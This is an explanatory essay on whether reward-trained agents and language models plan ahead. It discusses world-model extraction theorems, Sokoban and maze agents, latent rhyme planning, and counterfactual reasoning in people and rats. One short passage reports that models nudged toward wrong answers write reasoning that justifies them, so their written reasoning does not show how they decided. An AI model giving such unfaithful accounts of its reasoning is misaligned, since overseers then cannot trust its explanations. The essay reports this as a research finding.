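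The agent is a policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90% as often as an ideal agent. This requirement, called a regret bound, does not restrict how the agent works or how it was trained.

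The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time, and an observer who doesn't know this figure wants to infer it from the robot's choices. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press button A first, and then the door must open at most k times in ten pushes, or it can press button B first, and then the door must open more than k times. The observer needs only the robot's first action, which shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely.

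The observer starts with a low k and raises it. An ideal robot chooses as follows:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | A |

The robot switches at k = 7. The estimate is the switching point minus one half, divided by the number of pushes, so it is 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

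An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. If the two alternatives have chances of 52% and 48%, a robot with δ = 0.1 can choose either and still meet the bound. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate P̂ is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when the robot can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.02 at depth 1,001. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate, so even a robot that does only half as well as possible gives an error of at most 0.03 at depth 1,001. Rare events are an exception, because an error of 0.02 is large for something that happens once in a hundred tries.

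The result does not hold for short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern what happens right after their first action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best for each goal. If all the buttons in a room do the same thing, for example, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities of the outcomes, so those probabilities can't be inferred from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough model from a short-sighted agent's policy, however well the agent performs.

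They also tried the extraction on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the extracted model was still fairly accurate. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. However, these agents had explicit models from the start, so the experiment shows that the extraction works but doesn't show that model-free training produces a model.

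### Chance and hidden states

The original proof covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances and can see everything relevant. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. If an agent acts partly at random, its choices still reveal a world model, provided its failure rate is below one half. With a higher failure rate allowed, the agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to do well only on goals with two alternatives, whereas the original proof used goals with very many.

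The extension to hidden states applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. An agent that meets the bound must still have the true transition probabilities encoded in its policy. Cifuentes explains that the goals concern the real states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could do well without a model of the hidden states, and the result would not hold.

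### A model that nobody consults

Richens and colleagues say that an agent need not use a model that can be recovered from its policy. They proved that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Similarly, someone who knows some astronomy could work out the phases of the moon from tide tables, but a sailor who looks up the time of high tide in them is not reasoning about the moon.

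In Cifuentes's proof, when states are hidden, an ideal agent can achieve the goals by choosing the right first action and then moving at random. It has to judge which bet is better, but it doesn't have to work out a route. Someone else could calculate all the right first actions in advance and store them in a table. The extraction procedure would recover an accurate model from the table, although the agent would only be looking up answers.

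The number of possible goals grows very quickly with depth, which is a good reason to think that a general agent must compute its answers rather than store them. But the proofs use only some of those goals. The set that Cifuentes uses grows in proportion to n, and a table could easily hold the answers. The argument for computation therefore depends on how general the agent is, and the theorem does not show that the computation would be planning.

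The term "world model" causes part of the confusion. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term is still ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. In that broad sense, the theorem shows that sufficiently general agents have world models. If a world model must be an internal representation that the agent itself uses to predict the results of its actions, researchers need evidence from inside the agent, such as that from the Sokoban experiments.

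The two lines of work complement each other but do not yet overlap. The theorem applies to agents that pursue many different goals, but it does not show how those agents use their models. The Sokoban agent uses its model to plan, but the theorem does not apply to it because the agent always has the same goal.

### From origin to mechanism

A system trained by reward does not have to work by repeating what was rewarded. The contrast between people and reward-trained systems wrongly infers how these systems work from how they were made. Eyes exist because animals with better eyes left more offspring, but an eye works by detecting light. Similarly, past rewards explain why the Sokoban network has its weights, but when the network is given a new board, it uses those weights to extend routes across the board and drop the ones that are blocked.

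Dennett's comparison with evolution left open whether training by reward had ever produced a planner, and the Sokoban agent shows that it has. Unlike the rats that learned to press levers, the network did not start with an ability to learn what its actions cause. Its designers gave it repeated computation and a grid that matches the board. These features contributed to its planning, but neither is a model of the game or a search algorithm.

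The argument's first premise is that past reward fixes what a reward-trained system does, and its second is that representations of possible futures do not guide what past reward fixes. These premises are not both true of the Sokoban agent under either of two meanings of "fixes". If the word means only that past reward shaped the system, the second premise is false, because changing the route the agent represents changes where it goes. If it means that the system uses only a record of what was rewarded, the first premise is false, because the agent works out a new route for each new board.

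The theorem weakens the argument less. It counts against the first premise in the narrower sense, because the policy of a sufficiently general agent contains information about what actions lead to, not just about which actions were rewarded. It doesn't count against the second premise, because a policy can contain information that doesn't guide the agent.

The arrows have the features one would expect of a representation of the future. They can be wrong, as when an early route turns out to be blocked, and the network can correct them before it acts. They also have the form "If X, then Y", which Seligman and colleagues took as the minimum for prospection. In this case, if a box reaches this square, it will go right. A defender of the contrast might say the arrows are only internal signals that happen to come before certain moves, but these features count against that.

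### How far the planning reaches

A better defence is that the Sokoban agent does plan, but its planning is too narrow to matter. It can plan only steps and pushes on a grid, where the result of every move is certain and nothing is hidden. Unlike a person who learned Sokoban minutes ago, it cannot decide to pursue a different goal, such as trapping a box in a corner, or use what it knows about boxes to solve another kind of problem.

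Some evidence supports this view. Taufeeque and colleagues' network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its routes faded when they became too long. It solved a 40-by-40 level only after the researchers made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. The weak results from Mini PacMan also suggest that planning emerges more clearly in some games than in others. And since short-sighted agents can succeed without a model, many reward-trained systems may never need to learn one.

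But the network can also plan in situations that differ from those it trained on. Bush and colleagues' agent formed plans on boards with extra boxes and targets, and on boards where walls appeared or disappeared during play. The result on the larger board also supports this, because the researchers had to strengthen the method but not replace it. A network that had only memorised good moves for small boards would have had no such method to strengthen.

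The original claim was that reward-trained systems do not look ahead. Defending it by pointing to their narrowness weakens it to the claim that they look ahead in fewer domains and for fewer purposes than people do. This may well be true of the systems in these experiments, but the difference is one of degree and could shrink as training covers more goals. The theorem gives some reason to expect this, because an agent cannot become good at many multi-step goals without learning more about what its actions lead to. Language models are a harder test, because their training covers far more than one puzzle, but most of it consists of predicting text.

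## Planning in language models

Engineers first train a language model on a vast amount of text to predict each token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. They train it by reward only later, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or correct solutions to maths problems.

The description "trained by conditioning" therefore only partly fits language models. Text prediction is closer to Pavlovian than to instrumental conditioning, because the model learns which words tend to follow others, and its output doesn't affect what comes next. If it predicts the wrong word, the text still continues with the right one. In reward training, the model continues from its own words, and the reward depends on what results.

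Even text prediction can call for something like looking ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that comes later. Suppose such sentences end in "an accountant" 70% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 25% and "an auditor" 5%. The right probability for "an" is then 75%. In general:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | continuation) × P(continuation | text)

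The sum runs over every possible continuation. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, take this formula to mean that training on the next word encourages a model to consider whole continuations first. But the formula holds for any perfect predictor, however it works. A model might reach 75% just from having seen "an" often after similar phrases, without representing accountants.

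### Plans in writing

A language model can plan in the text it writes or in its internal activations. Planning in the activations is called latent planning. Written planning looks much like a person thinking aloud. The model proposes an approach, works through its consequences, and drops it if it fails.

Reward training has greatly improved this kind of planning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reward on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, without showing it how to reason. During training, the model's written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to go back over earlier steps. Its accuracy on a US mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71%.

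Longer reasoning helps partly because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and every token it writes becomes part of its input. A thousand tokens of reasoning therefore allow a thousand further rounds of computation, with the intermediate results kept in the text. This weakens the argument of some sceptics, mentioned in *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), that a system with fixed computation per token can't reason in a principled way on its own. The Sokoban agent also solved more levels when it had extra rounds of computation before moving.

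The written reasoning doesn't always show how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues report that when researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. In such cases the model already favoured an answer before it wrote the reasoning, which is a sign of latent planning.

### What counts as latent planning

Researchers have often looked for latent planning by training a probe to predict a model's later words from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a successful probe is not enough to show planning. If a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but counting in twos takes no planning. As in the Sokoban study, a successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

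They propose a stricter definition. A model plans latently if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that does two things:

1. It causes the model to produce that word or concept further on, beyond the very next token.
2. It causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen call the first forward planning and the second backward planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

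The definition requires evidence of cause and effect, but it doesn't require the model to compare alternatives, which people usually understand planning to include. A model could meet both conditions by settling on one word and writing towards it.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning in language models comes from how they write rhymes. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had broken down the model's activity into features, patterns that each respond to a particular concept. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

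When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. The line no longer included a comparison with a starving animal, so the planned word had shaped the words before it as well as the ending. They also inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some.

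This example meets both conditions, and the two candidates suggest that the model had more than one ending available. But as Maar and colleagues point out, the study covered a small number of examples from one model, and outsiders can't repeat it because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models, which have public weights and range in size from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They began with sentences like the one about financial records. All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but only the largest was right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "an". The two smallest always wrote "a". In a similar task, some of the smaller models worked out how many dogs were left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so failing to work out the later word doesn't fully explain their mistakes.

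The models had features for the planned word, such as "accountant", before they wrote the "a" or "an" that precedes it. Where "an" was correct, switching these features off made models that had succeeded do worse, and making the features five times as strong helped models that had failed. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because the models wrote "a" by default.

The planned word "accountant" evidently makes "an" more likely mostly through other features that select the article, so the model does more than follow a direct association between two words that often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening or removing the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed. The effects were much weaker than when the other features could change.

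This is planning over a very short distance. The same models did worse with couplets, where the largest rhymed about 60% of the time. The larger models showed forward planning when the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme sound at the end of the first line with those for another, switching to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took second lines written under this influence and removed the last word. If the model had been writing towards the new rhyme, these lines should have made that rhyme easier to reach than the original lines did, but there was no clear difference. The models seem to write most of the second line with little planning, then use the first line to find the rhyme when the end is near.

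### The same question in 23 models

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after studying 23 models from four families, each with 1 to 32 billion weights. To change a rhyme, they averaged a model's activations over 85 lines ending in one sound, did the same for another sound, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations at a single token. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

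Steering also changed the middle of the line. One model, Gemma2 9B, followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then deleted the first line of such couplets and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. Even without the first line, all 23 models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have led towards the rhyme. In a separate test with questions, steering a model towards a different answer also changed its choice of "a" or "an".

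Maar and colleagues call latent planning universal, while Hanna and Ameisen found little of it in couplets, even though both teams tested Qwen-3 models. Differences between their tests may explain this. A model can beat chance with only a slight tendency to prepare for the rhyme. The averaged activations may also reflect the lines' topics, not only their sound. Lines that rhyme with "light" are often about night and brightness, so adding their average could shift the topic, and a line about brightness tends to end in "light" even if the model didn't plan the rhyme.

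### Stored in many models, used in few

Where a model keeps the information also matters. Claude's planned words appeared at the line break, whereas the steering in all 23 models worked on the last word of the first line. The model's state at the word "fright" naturally contains the sound of "fright", so changing it there may do little more than change which word the model rhymes with, as editing the poem would.

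Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore compared the two positions in 14 models with up to 70 billion weights. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the word appeared. In the largest model of each family, these probes did much better than probes trained on the tokens that followed. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. This suggests that at least the larger models had stored information about the coming rhyme at the line break.

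The researchers then checked whether the models used it. They ran a model on two versions of a line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". During the first run, they replaced the activations at one position with those from the second run. After one successful replacement, the model followed the line ending in "fright" with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table shows how often the model's continuation rhymed with the word from the second run when they replaced the activations in every layer at that position.

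| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied much on the line break. None of the other 13 models exceeded 7% there. Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, the components that copy information from one position to another. Replacing what these five heads copied from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, nearly as often as replacing everything at the best single layer (63%).

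These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, but the contrast between 67% and 7% is too large for the small sample to matter much. In most of these models, a probe can read the coming rhyme at a place where changing it makes no difference, so the information about the future there doesn't guide what the model does. The other models may still plan, since they may prepare for the rhyme by using the last word as they write.

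### False first steps

Some studies measure how a model's planning changes as it writes. Yan and colleagues propose that a model's early plans are poor because a prompt written by a person differs from the model's own language. In their account, this difference creates uncertainty about how to respond, so the model relies on general expectations at first, and its plans improve as its own text accumulates.

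In one experiment, two language models, one with 7 billion weights and the other with 8 billion, each wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. The researchers tried to predict each guess from the model's activations eight tokens earlier. Towards the end of the lists, their predictions accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model's guesses and almost all of it in the other's.

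They interpret this as increasingly firm planning, but Hanna and Ameisen warn about this kind of evidence. The models in the study always chose the most probable token, which can lead a model into a repetitive pattern. Its later numbers would then be easy to predict, just as 8 is easy to predict after 2, 4 and 6. The study didn't alter the activations to see whether the numbers changed.

The second experiment produced the false first steps that the paper's title refers to. The models saw 64 numbers drawn at random around some average and had to continue the list. When the average was 10, Llama's first number was typically about −2, though its later numbers settled close to the right average. When it continued a list of its own numbers, its first number averaged 9.4. The Qwen model showed the same tendency more weakly. These results support the idea that models do better when continuing their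 own text, at least in this task. But a poor first answer followed by better ones could also come from a model that adjusts to each new number without planning any of them.

### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour and activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as an agent in a maze. The model received the whole maze as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time, reasoning in writing before each move.

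On 7 by 7 grids, 97% of the model's moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a preference for particular directions. It could also pursue a means to an end. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This resembles a habit. Like people and rats, the model can act for a goal in one situation and follow an old association in another.

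Probes recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's activations. They identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions on average. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% would have been right if this map were accurate. Some of the failures may therefore have come from the model's inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

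This figure overstates how much the map explains, because some wrong moves would match it by luck. In an open area, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Overall, the real maze accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the map, at about 87% compared with 82.5%. The map did better only when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, which also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

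The researchers also tried to read off the next ten moves all at once. The table shows how often their best probe predicted the first move, and how often it got the first five moves right before the model had reasoned.

| Prediction | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five moves | 7.3% | lower than before | 0.1% |

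Reasoning made the model's next move easier to read and the longer route harder to read. The model may first represent the route roughly and then represent mainly the next step. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because a path through a maze often continues in the same direction for several squares.

The researchers also didn't show that these maps and plans guide the model. Altering the activations at a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read them, didn't change its moves. Altering them at every layer changed its moves only when the researchers did so at the tokens that described the maze or at the one just before the answer. The evidence is therefore weaker than for the Sokoban agent, whose route researchers could redirect by changing its plan.

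### Unfamiliar games

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Today's strongest models can do far more, as shown by their scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to discover how each game works. When ARC Prize, which runs the test, released it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. The programmer Simon Willison reports that later that year OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

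To score that well, a model has to learn what its actions do and use that knowledge, often over many steps, because repeating moves that earned rewards in familiar games isn't enough. But the score doesn't show how the model does this. It might search through possible moves in its activations, write out its plans, or rely on rules of thumb that transfer well to new games.

The gap between the two setups suggests that much of the model's success depends on what it can carry forward from earlier work, and not only on what it computes before a single move. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. It also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

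ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model chose which notes to carry forward, including records of objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. Such notes are better evidence of planning than a score because they set down a course of action before the model has completed it. To find out whether the notes guided its play, researchers would have to change them and see whether the model's moves changed too.

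### Belief that outruns the data

The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, defend a stronger version of the contrast between people and machines. They accept that AI predicts well, but argue that because it predicts from past data, its beliefs can only be as strong as the evidence it has received. People can believe something the evidence doesn't yet support, work out what would have to be true, and run experiments to get the missing evidence. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch between belief and evidence a data–belief asymmetry and consider it essential to new knowledge.

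Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin agreed that machines heavier than air could not fly. Otto Lilienthal died in a glider crash in 1896. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". Samuel Langley's aircraft failed in public just over two months before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

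The brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They watched how birds positioned their wings in a turn, studied earlier attempts, and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes. Their measurements showed that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high. On this account, their belief led them to gather the data.

Felin and Holweg contrast this with an imaginary language model trained on everything written up to 1633. The model would reject Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun, because most of its texts put the Earth at the centre. They conclude that a language model can't generate new knowledge except by a fluke.

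The flight example supports part of this argument. The Wrights acted on a possibility that most experts dismissed, and they produced new evidence. But they already had evidence from birds and earlier gliders, and a growing understanding of why others had failed, while LeConte relied on a fact about weight that mattered less than he thought. Their advantage came largely from better evidence and a better causal model. Belief alone would not have helped, and Felin and Holweg admit that it is hard to tell in advance which unsupported beliefs are ahead of their time and which are delusions.

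Some AI systems also produce new data. AlphaZero did so by playing against itself, and it explored moves it had rarely tried because they might be better than the evidence so far suggested. This is much narrower than inventing an experimental tool such as the wind tunnel, but it goes beyond summarizing what others have written.

The Galileo example applies best to a model trained only to predict text. Even such a model need not give the most common opinion, since a prompt can call for an unusual one. Reward training weakens the argument further because, when the reward depends on a correct answer, training favours whatever leads to correct answers, even if it rarely appears in books.

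### Open problems in mathematics

Open mathematical problems directly test the claim about new knowledge, because nobody has written down their solutions. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that in 2026 OpenAI published new results that an internal version of its model Astra had found on ten such problems.

According to the company, finding them took about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into papers.

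These results refute the claim that language models can't generate new knowledge. Ten such results can't plausibly be flukes, and the model couldn't have copied the arguments because nobody had written them before.

Solving a problem that mathematicians had discussed for years is also better evidence than the number of papers. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concludes that discovery in mathematics has likely sped up, but notes that the value of AI's contributions is hard to measure. Submissions have doubled in some areas in less than a year, but the increase could reflect many minor results.

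Felin and Holweg allowed in a footnote that future systems might reproduce the human abilities they describe. But elsewhere they presented the limit as structural, writing that a language model "cannot go beyond the realms covered by the inputs". They also pointed to François Chollet's original ARC test as a way to check whether AI can solve unfamiliar problems. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in that series, are also evidence against their view.

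Another part of their argument holds up better. They regard formulating a problem as a higher ability than solving one, and people had formulated the problems that Astra worked on. Formulating a problem well can take considerable work. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected problems posed by Paul Erdős, some of them ambiguous, and worked out the most sensible version of each. Solving a listed problem doesn't show whether a model could have thought it worth asking, though a proof often requires its author to pose smaller problems along the way.

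Felin and Holweg also point to a real difference in how people and machines learn language. A child hears roughly 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years. Felin and Holweg put the training text of the largest models in early 2024 at about 13 trillion tokens, more than 350,000 times as much. People learn language from far less text, but the amount of experience a learner needs doesn't show whether it can look ahead.

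Mathematics also leaves out much of what the Wrights did. Checking a proof doesn't require building anything, but the brothers had to decide which experiments were worth the time and money, and risk their lives on the results. They had to ask why earlier aircraft had failed and what a different wing would have done. Counting solved problems doesn't measure that kind of counterfactual thought.

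## Counterfactual thought and what planning needs of it

People often use "counterfactual thinking" to refer to three different abilities. A glider builder might use all three after a crash. The builder might predict how a new wing will perform, which requires knowing what an act would cause. The builder might also judge whether the old glider would have stayed up that day with a different wing, which means imagining the same flight, in the same wind, with only the wing changed. And if a rival flew the other design in the same wind, the builder can learn from the rival's result. This requires neither of the other two abilities, because the builder can see what the other option achieved.

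### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions of association concern what one observation indicates about another. Questions of intervention concern what would happen if someone did something. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened on a particular occasion if someone had acted differently, given what actually happened. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) complain that many supposedly counterfactual tests of AI systems only contain questions about interventions.

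A structural causal model makes the difference exact. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes the model as a set of background variables with known probabilities, plus a rule for each other variable that determines its value from its causes. An intervention replaces one of these rules with a chosen value and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose that fish gather in one of two ponds each day, the north pond on 80 days out of 100 and the south pond on the other 20. An angler catches something if she goes to the right pond and nothing otherwise. If U is the pond with the fish, X is the pond she visits and Y = 1 means a catch, the rule for Y is:

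Y = 1 if X = U, and 0 otherwise

On some days she sees birds circling over the fish and follows them, but her logbook doesn't mention the birds. Her 100 days look like this:

| Where the fish were | Days | She went north | She went south |
|---|---|---|---|
| North pond | 80 | 60 (catch every time) | 20 (no catch) |
| South pond | 20 | 5 (no catch) | 15 (catch every time) |

A newcomer who can't see the birds wants to know about the south pond. The logbook answers the question of association. The angler caught something on 15 of the 35 days she went south, so P(Y = 1 | X = south) is 15/35, or about 43%. But the newcomer would go there without any birds to follow. For the newcomer the question is one of intervention, which Pearl writes with "do":

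P(Y = 1 | do(X = south)) = P(U = south) = 20%

Now suppose the newcomer goes north one day and catches nothing. Would the south pond have been better that day? Answering takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background from what happened. The north pond had no fish, so the fish were in the south pond.
2. Action: change the newcomer's choice to the south pond, but leave the fish where they were.
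3. Prediction: apply the rule. X now equals U, so Y = 1.

The answer is 100%, although the same pond offered only a 20% chance that morning.

Abduction rarely gives certainty. If the newcomer catches fish on only three days out of four at the right pond, an empty bucket has two possible explanations. The fish may have been in the south pond (a chance of 0.2), or they may have been in the north pond and the newcomer was unlucky (0.8 × 0.25, also 0.2). Each explanation is therefore 50% likely, so the chance that the newcomer would have caught fish at the south pond is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. For an intervention, the chance is 0.2 × 0.75, or 15%.

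The same distinction applies to AI systems that simulate their environment. *World Models* (2026), a survey of such systems, stresses that a counterfactual simulation has to keep the circumstances inferred from the original event. Rerunning the simulation with a different action, without keeping those circumstances, does not show what would have happened in that event.

### Why planning does not need hindsight

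It follows from the definition of planning that a planner needs to answer questions of intervention but not counterfactual ones:

1. Planning means choosing an action by predicting the consequences of possible actions.
2. While the agent is planning, it has not yet performed any of these actions, so none of them has an outcome.
3. A counterfactual question takes an outcome as given and asks what a different action would have led to. A question about an action that has no outcome yet is a question of intervention.
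4. An agent that can answer questions of intervention therefore has all the predictions it needs in order to plan.

Association is not enough for planning. The logbook makes the newcomer's prospects at the south pond look more than twice as good as they are, so the newcomer might choose it because it is closer. Hindsight can be correct and still not help with the next decision. If the fish choose a pond anew each night, the newcomer should go north again tomorrow, even though the south pond would certainly have been better today.

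If the fish tend to stay put, the newcomer who catches nothing today should change the plan for tomorrow. This requires inferring where the fish are, much as in abduction, but only to predict the result of a future visit. Look-ahead search like AlphaZero's also works forward from the present position and does not evaluate how a finished game might have gone.

An agent's own inclinations make the distinction between planning and counterfactual thought slightly less clear. Suppose the angler feels drawn to the south pond by birds she has only half noticed. The fish were in the north pond on 20 of the 35 days she went south, so when she feels drawn south, she would do better to go north. Asking what would happen in the north, given that she is about to go south, combines two incompatible acts, as a counterfactual does. But nothing has happened yet, and she can treat her inclination as one more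 observation when choosing.

A system could therefore plan well without any counterfactual thought, and poor scores on counterfactual questions don't show that it can't plan. Anyone who defines agency as having counterfactual models needs a reason other than planning.

### What hindsight is for

Outside planning, people use counterfactual thought to compare what happened with what might have happened. Lecture slides from MPI-SWS, a German research institute for software systems, summarise much of the psychology. Olympic silver medallists were less happy on learning their result than bronze medallists, apparently because the silver medallists thought about the gold they had missed, while the bronze medallists thought about going home with nothing. Tourists who survived the 2004 tsunami thought about how things could have been worse ten times as often as about how they could have been better.

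Blame and explanation also depend on counterfactual thought. When a prescription harms a patient, people hold the doctor more responsible if a better alternative was available. To decide whether one ball caused another to roll through a gate, people can imagine the scene without the first ball. If the second ball would have missed the gate, the first caused it to go through.

Hindsight also allows learning from a single case. In reports written after near misses, professional pilots moved from what they might have done differently to what they would do in future. One pilot wrote that they would not have started a landing if they had understood the controller, and resolved to repeat back every spoken instruction from then on. A learner that registered only the safe landing would have had nothing to correct. The pilot used the counterfactual to identify which part of the event mattered, and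 so had a better model for planning the next flight. Planning can benefit from this kind of thought but doesn't require it.

### Regret in people and rats

Disappointment requires only a result worse than expected. Regret, according to *Mice learn to avoid regret*, also involves recognising that one could have made a better decision and accepting responsibility for the error.

In 2004 Camille and colleagues used a simple gambling task to study regret in people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. Healthy volunteers cared about what the gamble they had turned down would have paid. According to *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression*, these forgone outcomes did not influence the patients, who reported no regret when the other choice would have been better. In *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2021)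 passed a weak current through the scalps of people without brain damage to alter activity in the same region, and the type of stimulation affected how much regret the participants reported.

These experiments give better evidence about the emotional effects of counterfactual inference than about the inference itself. Yu's volunteers saw on a screen what the other gamble would have paid, so they didn't have to work it out. Camille's patients may have lost the habit of comparing the two results, or the feeling that the comparison produces, but still been able to judge what would have happened in other situations.

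Steiner and Redish (2014), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret in rat decision-making*, looked for something similar in four rats. The rats ran between "restaurants" that each offered a different flavour of food after a random wait, which was up to 30 seconds for two of the rats and up to 45 seconds for the other two. A rat that left lost the offer and could only go on to the next restaurant. When a rat skipped a short wait and then met a long one, it was more likely to look back towards the restaurant it had left, more likely to accept the long wait, and quicker to eat the food when it came.

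Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum also fired as though the rat were back in the restaurant it had skipped, according to Science News' *Rats feel regret, experiment finds*. The rats did not show these signs when they got a bad offer after choosing correctly at the previous restaurant, so disappointment alone doesn't explain them.

The waits were independent of each other, so thinking about the last offer could not help a rat predict the next one. The activity is therefore good evidence that rats represent an option after giving it up. But a rat already knew how long the wait at the skipped restaurant would have been, so it only had to remember that offer and compare it with the present one, without inferring anything hidden. It is harder to say whether the rats felt regret, because people behaved differently in a comparable task. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During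 Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports that people became less likely to accept a poor offer after skipping a good one.

### Preparing for outcomes that exclude each other

A planner may also have to consider two incompatible possibilities before either has happened. In 2016 the psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf tested this with a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter drops a reward into the top, and it falls out of one of the two exits, so the only way to be sure of catching it is to cover both. Four-year-olds did so immediately and consistently, whereas two-year-olds and great apes mostly covered only one.

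Researchers disagree about what these failures show. Apes may find it physically awkward to cover two exits. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, reply that five of the 14 apes and monkeys they tested did cover both exits without being shown how, but then went back to covering one. They also cite another team's experiment with two parallel tubes. Chimpanzees covered both exits on 24.4% of trials when two rewards fell at once, but on only 3.4% when one reward fell unpredictably from either tube, even though covering both would have helped most then.

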